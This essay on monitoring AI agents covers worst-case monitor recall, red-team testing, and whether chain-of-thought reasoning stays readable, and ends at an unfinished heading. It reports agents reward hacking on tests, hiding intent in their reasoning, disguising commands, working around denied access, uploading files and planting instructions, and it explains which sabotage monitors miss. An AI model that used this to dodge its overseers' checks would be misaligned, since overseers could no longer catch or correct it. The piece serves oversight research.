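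Flaws of this kind can also survive for a long time. Anderson and Needham discuss security protocols, short exchanges of about two to five messages that computers use to establish each other's identity. One published protocol contained a serious error that nobody noticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham helped design in 1978, contained one that went unnoticed for seventeen. Years of ordinary use would have been poor evidence that either protocol was secure, because both gave the right result as long as everyone was honest.

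The paper also cites evidence that opponents need not be brilliant: surveys of banking systems and electricity meters had found that most real security failures came from people exploiting simple mistakes in design and management. An AI agent that turned against its developer might likewise do something crude that an ordinary debugging tool might well catch. Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from Satan's computer would help engineers who program Murphy's, but they do not suggest that a system's record against accidents would show how well it resists an opponent.

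### Average recall and worst-case recall

The difference can be written down exactly. Suppose that faults in agent runs come in several kinds. Kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the faults that occur by accident, and a monitor catches a share $r_i$ of them. The monitor's recall over accidents is an average, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

An agent that chooses its method need not follow those weights. Let $M$ be the set of methods open to it. If it knows the monitor well enough to pick the one most likely to succeed, the recall that matters is the lowest in the set:

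$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{i \in M} r_i$$

Here is an example with invented figures:

| Kind of fault | Share of accidental faults | Share caught | Contribution to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool errors | 70% | 95% | 66.5 points |
| Wrong values | 25% | 80% | 20 points |
| Omissions | 5% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| All faults | 100% | | 87 points |

The monitor catches 87 per cent of accidental faults but only 10 per cent of sabotage in which an agent leaves things out, as the backup agent may have done. A developer who knew only the monitor's average catch rate could not tell how rarely it catches this kind of sabotage.

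The average can also lead a developer to improve the wrong thing. Raising the catch rate for tool errors from 95 to 99 per cent would add 2.8 points to the average, while raising the rate for omissions from 10 to 60 per cent would add 2.5. A team with time for only one of these should work on tool errors if it wants fewer failed runs, but on omissions if it is worried about sabotage, because catching more tool errors would leave the worst case at 10 per cent.

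Recall is also hard to measure for rare faults. In a test set of 200 accidental faults with these proportions, only ten would be omissions. Suppose the monitor caught 174 of the 200, including one of the ten omissions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its average recall would be about five points either side of the estimate, but the interval for omissions would run from below 1 to about 45 per cent. A kind of fault that never happens by accident would be missing from the test set, so the monitor's recall for it would not affect the average.

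The accuracy scores for debugging tools are averages of this sort. A developer can use them to estimate how useful a tool will be on future failures, provided those failures resemble the test set.

Reweighting the average by how often saboteurs use each method is difficult. Textbooks told managers of information systems to base their security spending on a formal risk analysis, but the Butler Cox Foundation (1986) explained that reliable statistics on deliberate attacks were rarely available, and that a person who learned about a defence would change tactics to get round it. The weights are therefore unknown to begin with and can shift because of the monitor itself, whereas installing a better detector does not change how often machine faults occur.

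### If the agent does not know the weak spot

The worst case may be too pessimistic. It assumes that the agent knows which of its methods the monitor is least likely to catch, but a developer can keep the monitor's design and results from the agent. If the agent in the example chose among the three kinds of fault at random, the monitor would catch it in about 62 per cent of cases, the plain average of 95, 80 and 10. That is far better than 10 per cent, but still well below 87, because tool errors, which the monitor catches best, would no longer be more common than the other faults.

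An agent may also have to act many times. Suppose it always uses omissions, and the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of catching each one independently of the others. The probability that the monitor catches at least one of $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

which comes to 88 per cent for twenty attempts. A monitor that is weak on any single run could then be a serious obstacle to a long campaign. One confirmed case may also be enough to expose the rest, since investigators can go back through the agent's earlier runs if the logs still exist.

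Whether a 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt is enough depends on the harm. On average, the developer would first catch the agent on its tenth attempt. That might be early enough if the agent wanted to slightly bias every experiment in a year of research. But if a single omission could destroy the only copy of the audit records, the developer would have only a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

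The figure of 88 per cent also assumes that the monitor's chances of catching each omission are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Under OpenTelemetry's default settings, a monitor can't detect that the backup script skips a folder, so twenty nights of omissions give it no better chance than one. More generally, a monitor that misses something because of how it works, or because of what the log contains, will tend to miss it again.

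The effect can be large. In every row of the table below, the monitor's average recall for a single omission is 10 per cent. In the first row, each attempt is drawn independently, while in the other rows the agent chooses one plan and repeats it twenty times.

| What lies behind the average of 10% | Chance that the monitor catches at least one of 20 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Every attempt has an independent 10% chance | 88% |
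| One plan in five has a 50% chance at each attempt, the rest have none | 20% |
| The monitor always catches one plan in ten and never catches the rest | 10% |

If the catch rate $r$ varies from plan to plan, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ repetitions of a plan is $1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-r)^n]$. Because $(1-r)^n$ is a convex function of $r$, this chance is never higher than it would be for $n$ independent attempts with the same average catch rate. Copies of one model are also likely to produce similar plans, so spreading the attempts over many agents does not necessarily make them independent.

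The 88 per cent figure would be about right if the attempts were nearly independent, which may happen when the tasks differ a great deal and the agent has to find a new way of doing harm in each. Evaluators can check this by planting each of several harmful plans many times and counting how often the monitor catches each one. If the catches are concentrated in a few plans, the formula for independent attempts is wrong for that monitor.

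Reviewers may also misjudge what the monitor catches. If they dismiss half of the flagged omissions as honest mistakes, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts leads to a correct finding falls from 88 to 64 per cent, even if the outcomes of the attempts are independent.

### The runs that nobody opens

All these catch rates assume that the monitor reads the run. When errors, high costs or complaints decide which runs anyone reviews, the recall of the whole process is a product:

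$$R_{\text{total}} = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{real case}) \times P(\text{caught} \mid \text{selected real case})$$

Suppose those signals pick out 60 per cent of runs with accidental faults, but only 2 per cent of sabotaged runs that appear to have succeeded. If a tool reads the selected runs and correctly identifies 87 per cent of them, the process finds about 52 per cent of the accidents and less than 2 per cent of the sabotage. Even a perfect tool would find only 2 per cent of the sabotage, because it would read only the selected runs.

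Whether an accident raises an error is largely a matter of luck. An agent that conceals sabotage benefits when its run ends cleanly, costs the usual amount and leaves the user satisfied, so it would try to avoid producing the signals that lead developers to bugs. Complaints are a poor substitute for those signals because they depend on someone noticing the harm.

James Anderson made some allowance for this in the surveillance system he outlined. A security office might follow 50 to 100 users at a time, and could pick some of them at random. In a random sample, a run that looks clean is as likely to be drawn as any other. But the sample finds little unless it is large. If a company reads one run in a hundred, the chance that it opens at least one of twenty sabotaged runs is 18 per cent. With 10,000 runs a day, even that rate means reading 100 runs every day.

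A monitor that reads every run doesn't have to wait for an error, but people may then look only at what it flags. *Paradigms for the Reduction of Audit Trails* (Wetmore, 1993) reports that this happened with earlier detection software. Its developers assumed that a security officer would treat the results as a starting point and inspect the logs carefully, but most administrators relied on the software's conclusions alone and didn't look for anything it had missed.

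Even organisations that test agents for misbehaviour can lack a suitable monitor. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports on a 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In some runs, agents contacted real people with malicious files or left behind accounts that later agents could use. Some exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so difficulty with the task would not have been a reliable warning sign. The institute had no purpose-built, real-time monitoring for the evaluation. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersafety filters, and some of its prompts contained errors, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

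### Monitors built for an adversary

Developers design some monitoring methods for agents that may be working against them. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer believes is safe reviews a stronger model's work. In resampling, the developer asks the agent for the same step again and compares the answers.

Both approaches can flag a problem even if the run doesn't fail. A reviewing model with the full log of the backup repair could detect the missing folder. If a second answer to the same step copied all four folders, the difference would be a reason to check the first answer. Either method would produce the same warning if the folder had been left out by accident.

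Trusted monitoring also changes which model reviews the agent's work. A debugging team would naturally use the strongest model it could get. A developer who suspects that model can't simply use another copy of it as the judge, because the copy may share the aims that make the agent dangerous. The developer instead uses a less capable model that is easier to trust. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much of the agent's work the weaker model can follow.

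A debugging tool could perform many of the same checks. The larger difference is how people test the two. To test a monitor that has to withstand an adversary, evaluators use a red team, which is a group of people or models that play the adversary and try to do harm without alerting the monitor. Evaluators then mix the red team's runs, as known cases, with harmless runs to measure recall and the false-positive rate.

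A red-team test comes closer to measuring the worst case, since the red team looks for weak spots and concentrates on them. It can't be sure of finding the weakest. If $M_{\text{red}}$ is the set of methods that the red team tries, and all of them are also open to the agent, then

$$R_{\text{worst}} \le \min_{i \in M_{\text{red}}} r_i$$

The lowest catch rate in the test is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case rate. In the earlier example, a red team that thought of tool errors and wrong values but not omissions would report a worst case of 80 per cent, although the true figure is 10 per cent.

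Bad results are therefore easier to interpret than good ones. If the red team repeatedly gets past the monitor, the developer knows that the monitor has a weakness under those conditions. If the red team fails, the monitor may be strong, or the red team may not have been good enough. Anderson and Needham write, "It is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil". Even if testers check for every familiar mistake, somebody may still come up with a new one. The flaw in Needham's own protocol went unnoticed for seventeen years, although specialists had every opportunity to look for it.

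More attempts help only up to a point. If the monitor catches all of 50 independent attempts, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than about 6 per cent of similar attempts. If it catches all of 500, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Neither limit applies to a method that the red team never tried, and an agent able to find such a method could use it every time.

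### How strong was the red team?

Evaluators can apply a good result to a real agent only if they assume that the red team chose its methods at least as well as the agent would. They can make this assumption more believable by giving the red team advantages, such as a description of the monitor, plenty of time, or a report on which earlier attempts the monitor caught. If the red team still fails, an agent with less information would probably fail too. The argument is weaker when the red team consists of models that are less capable than the agent or that don't try hard to act as saboteurs.

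The assumption also goes out of date. A red team that is stronger than current agents may be weaker than those released several months later, but the monitor's published score stays the same. The result should therefore include the date and the names of the models.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Some of that evidence came from an exercise in which a red team worked from inside Anthropic. Such an exercise mostly provides evidence about opportunity. Red-team members try to cause harm because that is their assignment, so their success is weak evidence of whether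 a model would try of its own accord.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one very robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this limitation to change substantially within months, so the finding applies to February and March 2026 and can't be assumed to hold for later models.

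The terms of METR's access limit how much readers can check. The companies had no right to approve METR's final text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of their information, and they could remove or anonymise non-public details. METR says it marked such removals only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that the need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. These terms may have been necessary to get access. But they make it harder for outsiders to judge the strength of a red-team result, because the details they need, such as what the red team knew and what it was unable to do, are also the ones a company is most likely to withhold.

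### From red team to real misalignment

Even a strong red team may behave differently from a misaligned agent. A model told to commit sabotage may mention its instructions in its reasoning, or act more abruptly than a model whose aims came from training. This could make its sabotage easier to detect than a misaligned agent's. A monitor tuned on red-team runs might learn features specific to those runs, much as RecordRoute learned to spot planted errors by their wording.

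The model may also notice that it is being tested, as current models often do. If it behaved well for that reason, evaluators would have few natural cases of sabotage to study and would have to rely even more on instructed ones.

A worst-case score can also understate how well a monitor does in practice. A real agent might know nothing about the monitor, plan badly, or give itself away on its first attempt, so a monitor that did poorly against a well-informed red team could still catch it. Most of the frauds in the bank and meter surveys took little skill, and early cases of AI sabotage may be similar. If so, worst-case scores would be too low, at least until agents improve.

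A red team also doesn't cover every form of misalignment. Its members need a goal, which evaluators usually set in advance, such as damaging a piece of work or leaking data. An agent that games its score, or slowly takes on more access than it needs, may never do anything the evaluators specified. To find such behaviour, someone has to read ordinary runs without knowing what the harm would look like.

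Anderson and Needham mainly advised protocol designers to state their goals and starting assumptions explicitly. Evaluators need to do the same when they report a red-team score. "The monitor caught 80 per cent" means little unless they also report which harms they counted, what the red team knew, how many attempts it made, and how many harmless runs the monitor flagged.

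## What does an agent's written reasoning add, and can debugging spoil it?

In a red-team test, evaluators know which runs are sabotage, but in ordinary use an agent's actions may fit either a mistake or a deliberate act, as in the backup case. The chain of thought is the only part of the log where the agent may have written down whether it acted deliberately.

Agents sometimes write explicitly about deception in their reasoning. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reported that the models had done this.

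### Why a model would write down a bad intention

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and does a limited amount of computation for each one, so on a long problem it has to write out intermediate results and read them back. If a harmful plan takes many steps to work out, parts of it are likely to appear in the model's written reasoning.

Training also affects what the reasoning reveals. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An answer that admits to cheating scores badly, so the model learns to leave the admission out. If the grader never sees the reasoning, training does not directly discourage such admissions there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning may therefore contain information, such as an intent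 to misbehave, that outputs are "explicitly rewarded against displaying".

Neither argument covers every case. Leaving one folder out of a list takes almost no reasoning, so the backup agent could have done it on purpose without mentioning it. A model with good control over its own reasoning could also write out the steps and omit the motive.

### How much silence is worth

A small calculation shows how much weaker an innocent-looking chain of thought is as evidence than an explicit plan. Let $p$ be the share of such omissions that are deliberate, $v$ the share of deliberate ones in which the agent writes down its plan, and $f$ the share of honest slips in which a reader mistakes innocent text for a plan. Then

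$$P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{plan}) = \frac{pv}{pv + (1-p)f}$$

$$P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{no plan}) = \frac{p(1-v)}{p(1-v) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that one omission in a hundred is deliberate, and that readers see a plan in one honest slip in a thousand. These figures are invented, but they give the following results:

| Deliberate omissions with a written plan | Chance of intent if a plan appears | Chance of intent if none appears |
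| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.9% |

A clean chain of thought halves the suspicion in the first row, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but hardly changes it in the second. An investigator who doesn't know which row applies can still act on a written plan to misbehave, but can't clear an agent just because its reasoning looks innocent.

### What models leave out

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025 on how often models write down what influenced them. The researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models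 for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the hints.

These percentages probably make reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can easily use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. When METR repeated the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that the models had to work through in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised a different objection, which Exame also reports. A hint can shape the written steps even if the model never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not naming the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

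These results suggest that reasoning is better evidence about long, difficult schemes than about small choices. If an agent plans to take over a server, a monitor has a fair chance of finding the plan in the chain of thought, because the agent needs many steps to carry it out. Omitting `audit` is a small choice, closer to the simple hints.

Models can also recognise that they are in a test without writing it down. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic's researchers translate the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into plain English. They train one network to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. It refused on ethical grounds and never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its internal activity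 included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the method found such recognition in more than 5 per cent of cases, while written recognition stayed near zero in most of the 16. The descriptions are generated text, however, and may contain inaccurate phrases even when the reconstruction is good.

### Does reading the reasoning help a monitor?

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker and colleagues in March 2025, is a much-cited early test of whether reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They were training an OpenAI reasoning model, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. During training, the model found ways to pass the tests without solving the task, such as ending the program before the tests ran or having them skipped. GPT-4o, a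 weaker model, monitored it. GPT-4o caught 60 per cent of these cheats when it read only the agent's actions, and 95 per cent when it could also read the reasoning.

The gain was large because the agent often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to get round the tests, which was enough to tell reward hacking from a clumsy attempt at the task. A line that ends a program early may be ordinary code, so a monitor that has only the code must work out what the line does to the tests.

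A more recent test had the opposite result. In a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

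One possible explanation is that the monitor treated the agent's actions as justified because the agent's reasoning included a plausible excuse. Models used as judges similarly tend to favor confident wording. The agent and monitor also came from the same model family, and the institute warns that related models may miss the same problems. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, so the institute couldn't use an unrelated monitor. The institute believes this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

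The two results come from different models, agents and kinds of misbehaviour, so one doesn't refute the other. Exame also mentions tests published at the ICML conference in which reading the reasoning helped a monitor find problems that it missed from actions alone. A developer could use the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review every agent run that either pass flags. In the British simulation, that would have missed at most 19 per cent of the violations, since the pass without reasoning caught the other 81 per cent. Reviewing both sets of flags would also mean more false alarms, because each pass adds its own.

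### Training against the monitor

Baker and colleagues then used the monitor's verdicts in training, so that the model received a poor score if it cheated and wrote about it. A small amount of this training made the model cheat less and solve more tasks properly. After more training, it still cheated but stopped writing about it, and the monitor that read its reasoning caught very little.

An example with invented figures shows how the same penalty can have both effects. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and cheating always passes the tests unless the monitor flags the run, which then scores zero.

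| What the agent does | Chance that the monitor flags it | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries honestly | 0% | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 90% | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 20% | 0.8 |

At first the model always writes about its cheating, so honest attempts score better and training encourages them. Eventually a run cheats without mentioning it and scores far higher than honest runs or runs that mention their cheating, so training makes runs like it more common. The model doesn't need to know that a monitor exists, because the higher score is enough to reinforce the change.

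Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. But a developer who follows this advice leaves visible misbehaviour in the reasoning and has to find another way to stop it.

### Three ways to use a flag

Debugging doesn't have to create this pressure. It depends on what a developer does after the monitor flags some reasoning.

**Repairing the task or tool** puts no pressure on the reasoning. Suppose the backup agent wrote that it would leave out the `audit` folder to get a PASS, because the check always rejects an old file there. The developer learns that the check is faulty, fixes it, and adds a step that compares the folders on disk with those in the archive. Leaving out the folder now fails the check whatever the agent writes. In the table above, this repair would reduce the score for both kinds of cheating to zero.

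**Training the model against the flagged reasoning** means giving a low score to each run that the monitor flags, as Baker and colleagues did. This puts direct pressure on the model to stop mentioning its cheating. The pressure remains if a person sees only the flagged runs and confirms each cheat from the agent's actions before lowering the score, because an agent that cheats without mentioning it still keeps its high score. A developer can avoid this by using what the flags revealed to build a check on actions or results, and applying that check to every run.

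A developer who edits an agent's instructions, reruns the tasks and keeps the version with the fewest flags is choosing between versions by what the agent writes, even though the model's weights never change. Suppose 100 runs cheat and the monitor flags 90 of them. One new set of instructions halves the cheating and leaves 45 flags. Another asks for brief, professional reasoning and leaves 20 flags. A developer who goes by the count will keep the second set, even though all 100 runs still cheat.

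The same thing can happen when a company chooses between several trained versions of a model. The pressure is weaker than in reinforcement learning, since a person may compare ten versions while training compares millions of runs. But it is harder to notice, because no grader has access to the reasoning and the company could truthfully say that it never trained on the reasoning.

Even a grader that sees only outputs can affect the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls this spillover, where a model trained to write acceptable answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. So a developer who repairs a task and then trains on it should still measure whether the reasoning has changed.

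### When fewer flags are good news

Flag counts can't distinguish between a model that has stopped cheating and one that has stopped writing about it. If $N$ is the number of runs, $c$ the share that cheat and $r$ the monitor's recall, and there are no false alarms, the number of flags is

$$F = N \times c \times r$$

A drop in $F$ may come from a lower $c$, a lower $r$ or both. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs cheat and the monitor flags 90 of them. The developer retrains the model, runs another 1,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 18. An independent check then finds every run that really cheated:

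| | Before retraining | After, if 20 runs cheat | After, if 90 runs cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Missed | 10 | 2 | 72 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 20% |

If the check finds 20 cheats, the fix worked, because the model cheats a fifth as often and the monitor is as good as before. If it finds 90, the model cheats almost as often as before and the monitor's recall has fallen to 20 per cent. The monitor now misses 72 cheats instead of 10, so the company is worse off than before the retraining, although its dashboard shows the same 80 per cent drop in flags.

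The check doesn't have to cover all 1,000 runs. A developer could read 100 chosen at random from the 982 that the monitor left unflagged, a modest amount of work for distinguishing two missed cheats from 72. If the monitor missed two, the sample will contain neither of them about 80 per cent of the time. If it missed 72, the sample will contain about seven on average, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand.

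But the check has to detect cheating without relying on the reasoning, or it will miss the same cases as the monitor. That is often possible in coding, where a person can see that the tests never ran. It is much harder in the backup case, where comparing folders would show how many omissions there were but not the reason for them. After this kind of retraining, the reasoning is no longer good evidence of the motive either.

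### Accidental training on reasoning

AI companies have exposed reasoning to graders by mistake. OpenAI built a system to detect this automatically, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that graders had received the reasoning in some of them. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed OpenAI's account before publication, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

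Anthropic has reported larger exposures. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts the company's disclosure that about 8 per cent of chains of thought reached the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's runs near the end of training, and a miscommunication led to exposure in Opus 4. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first Opus 4.6 error.

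A grader may see the reasoning and ignore it, so exposure alone doesn't prove damage. OpenAI gave two main reasons to think little had changed. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability, a measure of how well a monitor can predict their misbehaviour, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

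Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was that training might have removed something rare. For example, if the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those runs, the model might learn to stop mentioning it. The monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed.

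Under these assumptions, the pressure would fall on 1.5 per cent of 0.1 per cent of all runs, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Even a small fraction of training at this scale can involve a lot of text. In a separate estimate, the reviewer supposes that the whole run used ten trillion tokens and that access to the reasoning changed the grader's score 1 per cent of the time, which would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens. The measurements could not rule out a 1 per cent effect, because graders with slightly different prompts might disagree more often than that.

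OpenAI also trained experimental models under deliberate pressure on their reasoning, nearly all of them with more affected samples than any released model. This didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The result is good evidence about those properties, but weaker evidence about rare remarks on a model's goals, which might disappear after much less training.

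The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3 per cent, that the training had taught the models to suppress such remarks. Even if it had, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, because the model would have to reason about how to carry them out. The bigger problem would be that developers might never learn that the model had such goals.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI says its current rule is that automated graders do not see the reasoning. A rule like this removes direct pressure on the reasoning, but training on outputs can still affect it. Developers also sometimes train new models on text from older ones, so a model could inherit a habit of leaving things out even if no grader ever saw its own reasoning. Redwood Research thinks these other routes may well matter more than the small amount of accidental training.

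### Monitorability in 2026

The evidence at the end of 2025 was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make them much harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could be about as capable as a larger one and easier to monitor, though it needed more compute. Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also made monitoring easier.

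In March 2026, OpenAI began publishing a related measure called controllability, the share of cases in which a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning. In a typical test, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A high score is a concern because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request may also be able to hide something in it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a score of 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking on chains of 10,000 characters. One model was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

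Six months later, controllability was much higher. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports these scores from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Controllability |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The March figure doesn't belong in this series because its test involved longer reasoning chains, which are harder to control. A high score shows only what a model can do when asked, so it doesn't establish that the model hides anything on its own.

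OpenAI also has more direct evidence of a decline. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better at this in some tests, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Like other red-team results, these are weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted, but the system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, also reports decreases in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations.

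The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the retraining problem, this could mean half as much misbehaviour, the same amount with half the recall, or something in between. OpenAI's monitors also read actions, so if the reasoning reveals less, recall need not fall by as much. Other evaluations also found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI can't tell how large it is from the flag count without knowing how recall changed on those tasks.

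What models write may also depend on whether they are being tested. In a November study of six models, summarised by Exame, OpenAI counted how often the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. They did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers should therefore measure monitorability on ordinary work as well as in tests.

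### What might be causing the decline

OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

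The finding on reinforcement learning differs from earlier work. The Decoder reports that in the study behind the March scores, which used openly available models, one type of reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Both results may be right for the models and training methods involved, but a developer can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will leave a model with little control over its reasoning.

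Astra's release made model architecture a public issue. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts said they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

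If this is right, the reasoning could lose much of its value as evidence even if a company keeps its graders from seeing it. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to how far they advance their models until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Developers may also be able to restore some monitorability through training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method puts pressure on the reasoning, but it uses no monitor, so the model can't raise its score by learning to evade one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of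 them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

The method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, but such reasoning may still leave out the motive. Before step 3, the backup agent could write that it will copy `accounts`, `mail` and `orders`. A reader could then predict the edit exactly and still not know why `audit` is missing.

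## What has routine monitoring at AI companies caught?

By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the coding agents its staff use for everyday programming. These agents can access some company systems and read the code for their own safeguards, and in some cases they can try to change that code. The monitoring covered the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. At the time, OpenAI's models had very little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

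### What OpenAI's monitor flagged

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, as the monitor. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor received the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their results. It read each session after it ended, and within 30 minutes it gave anything suspicious a category and a severity. People then reviewed those cases but didn't normally see the rest, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

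*How we monitor internal coding agents*, a forum post by an OpenAI researcher who worked on the system, says the system covers 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Counted in runs, up to 10,000 out of every ten million would be unmonitored. These runs aren't a random sample, because an engineer who builds an unusual set-up may also give the agent unusual access.

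Over the five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

The forum post lists four kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor found. Agents disguised commands to get them past monitors, used other copies of the model to get round restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and tried to manipulate the user with planted instructions. In one case that Tarre describes, a system refused an agent access, and the agent tried several workarounds, some of them disguised, before it settled on a method that the rules allowed. OpenAI found that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote it, after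 which similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

OpenAI's count of zero depends on how it defined the highest severity. An agent that disguises a command is concealing something, but OpenAI thought these agents were still trying to finish the user's task. An agent that deceived a safeguard to get its job done could therefore be rated below the highest severity. The researcher wrote that OpenAI had not yet detected real examples of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

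### What readers of the post disputed

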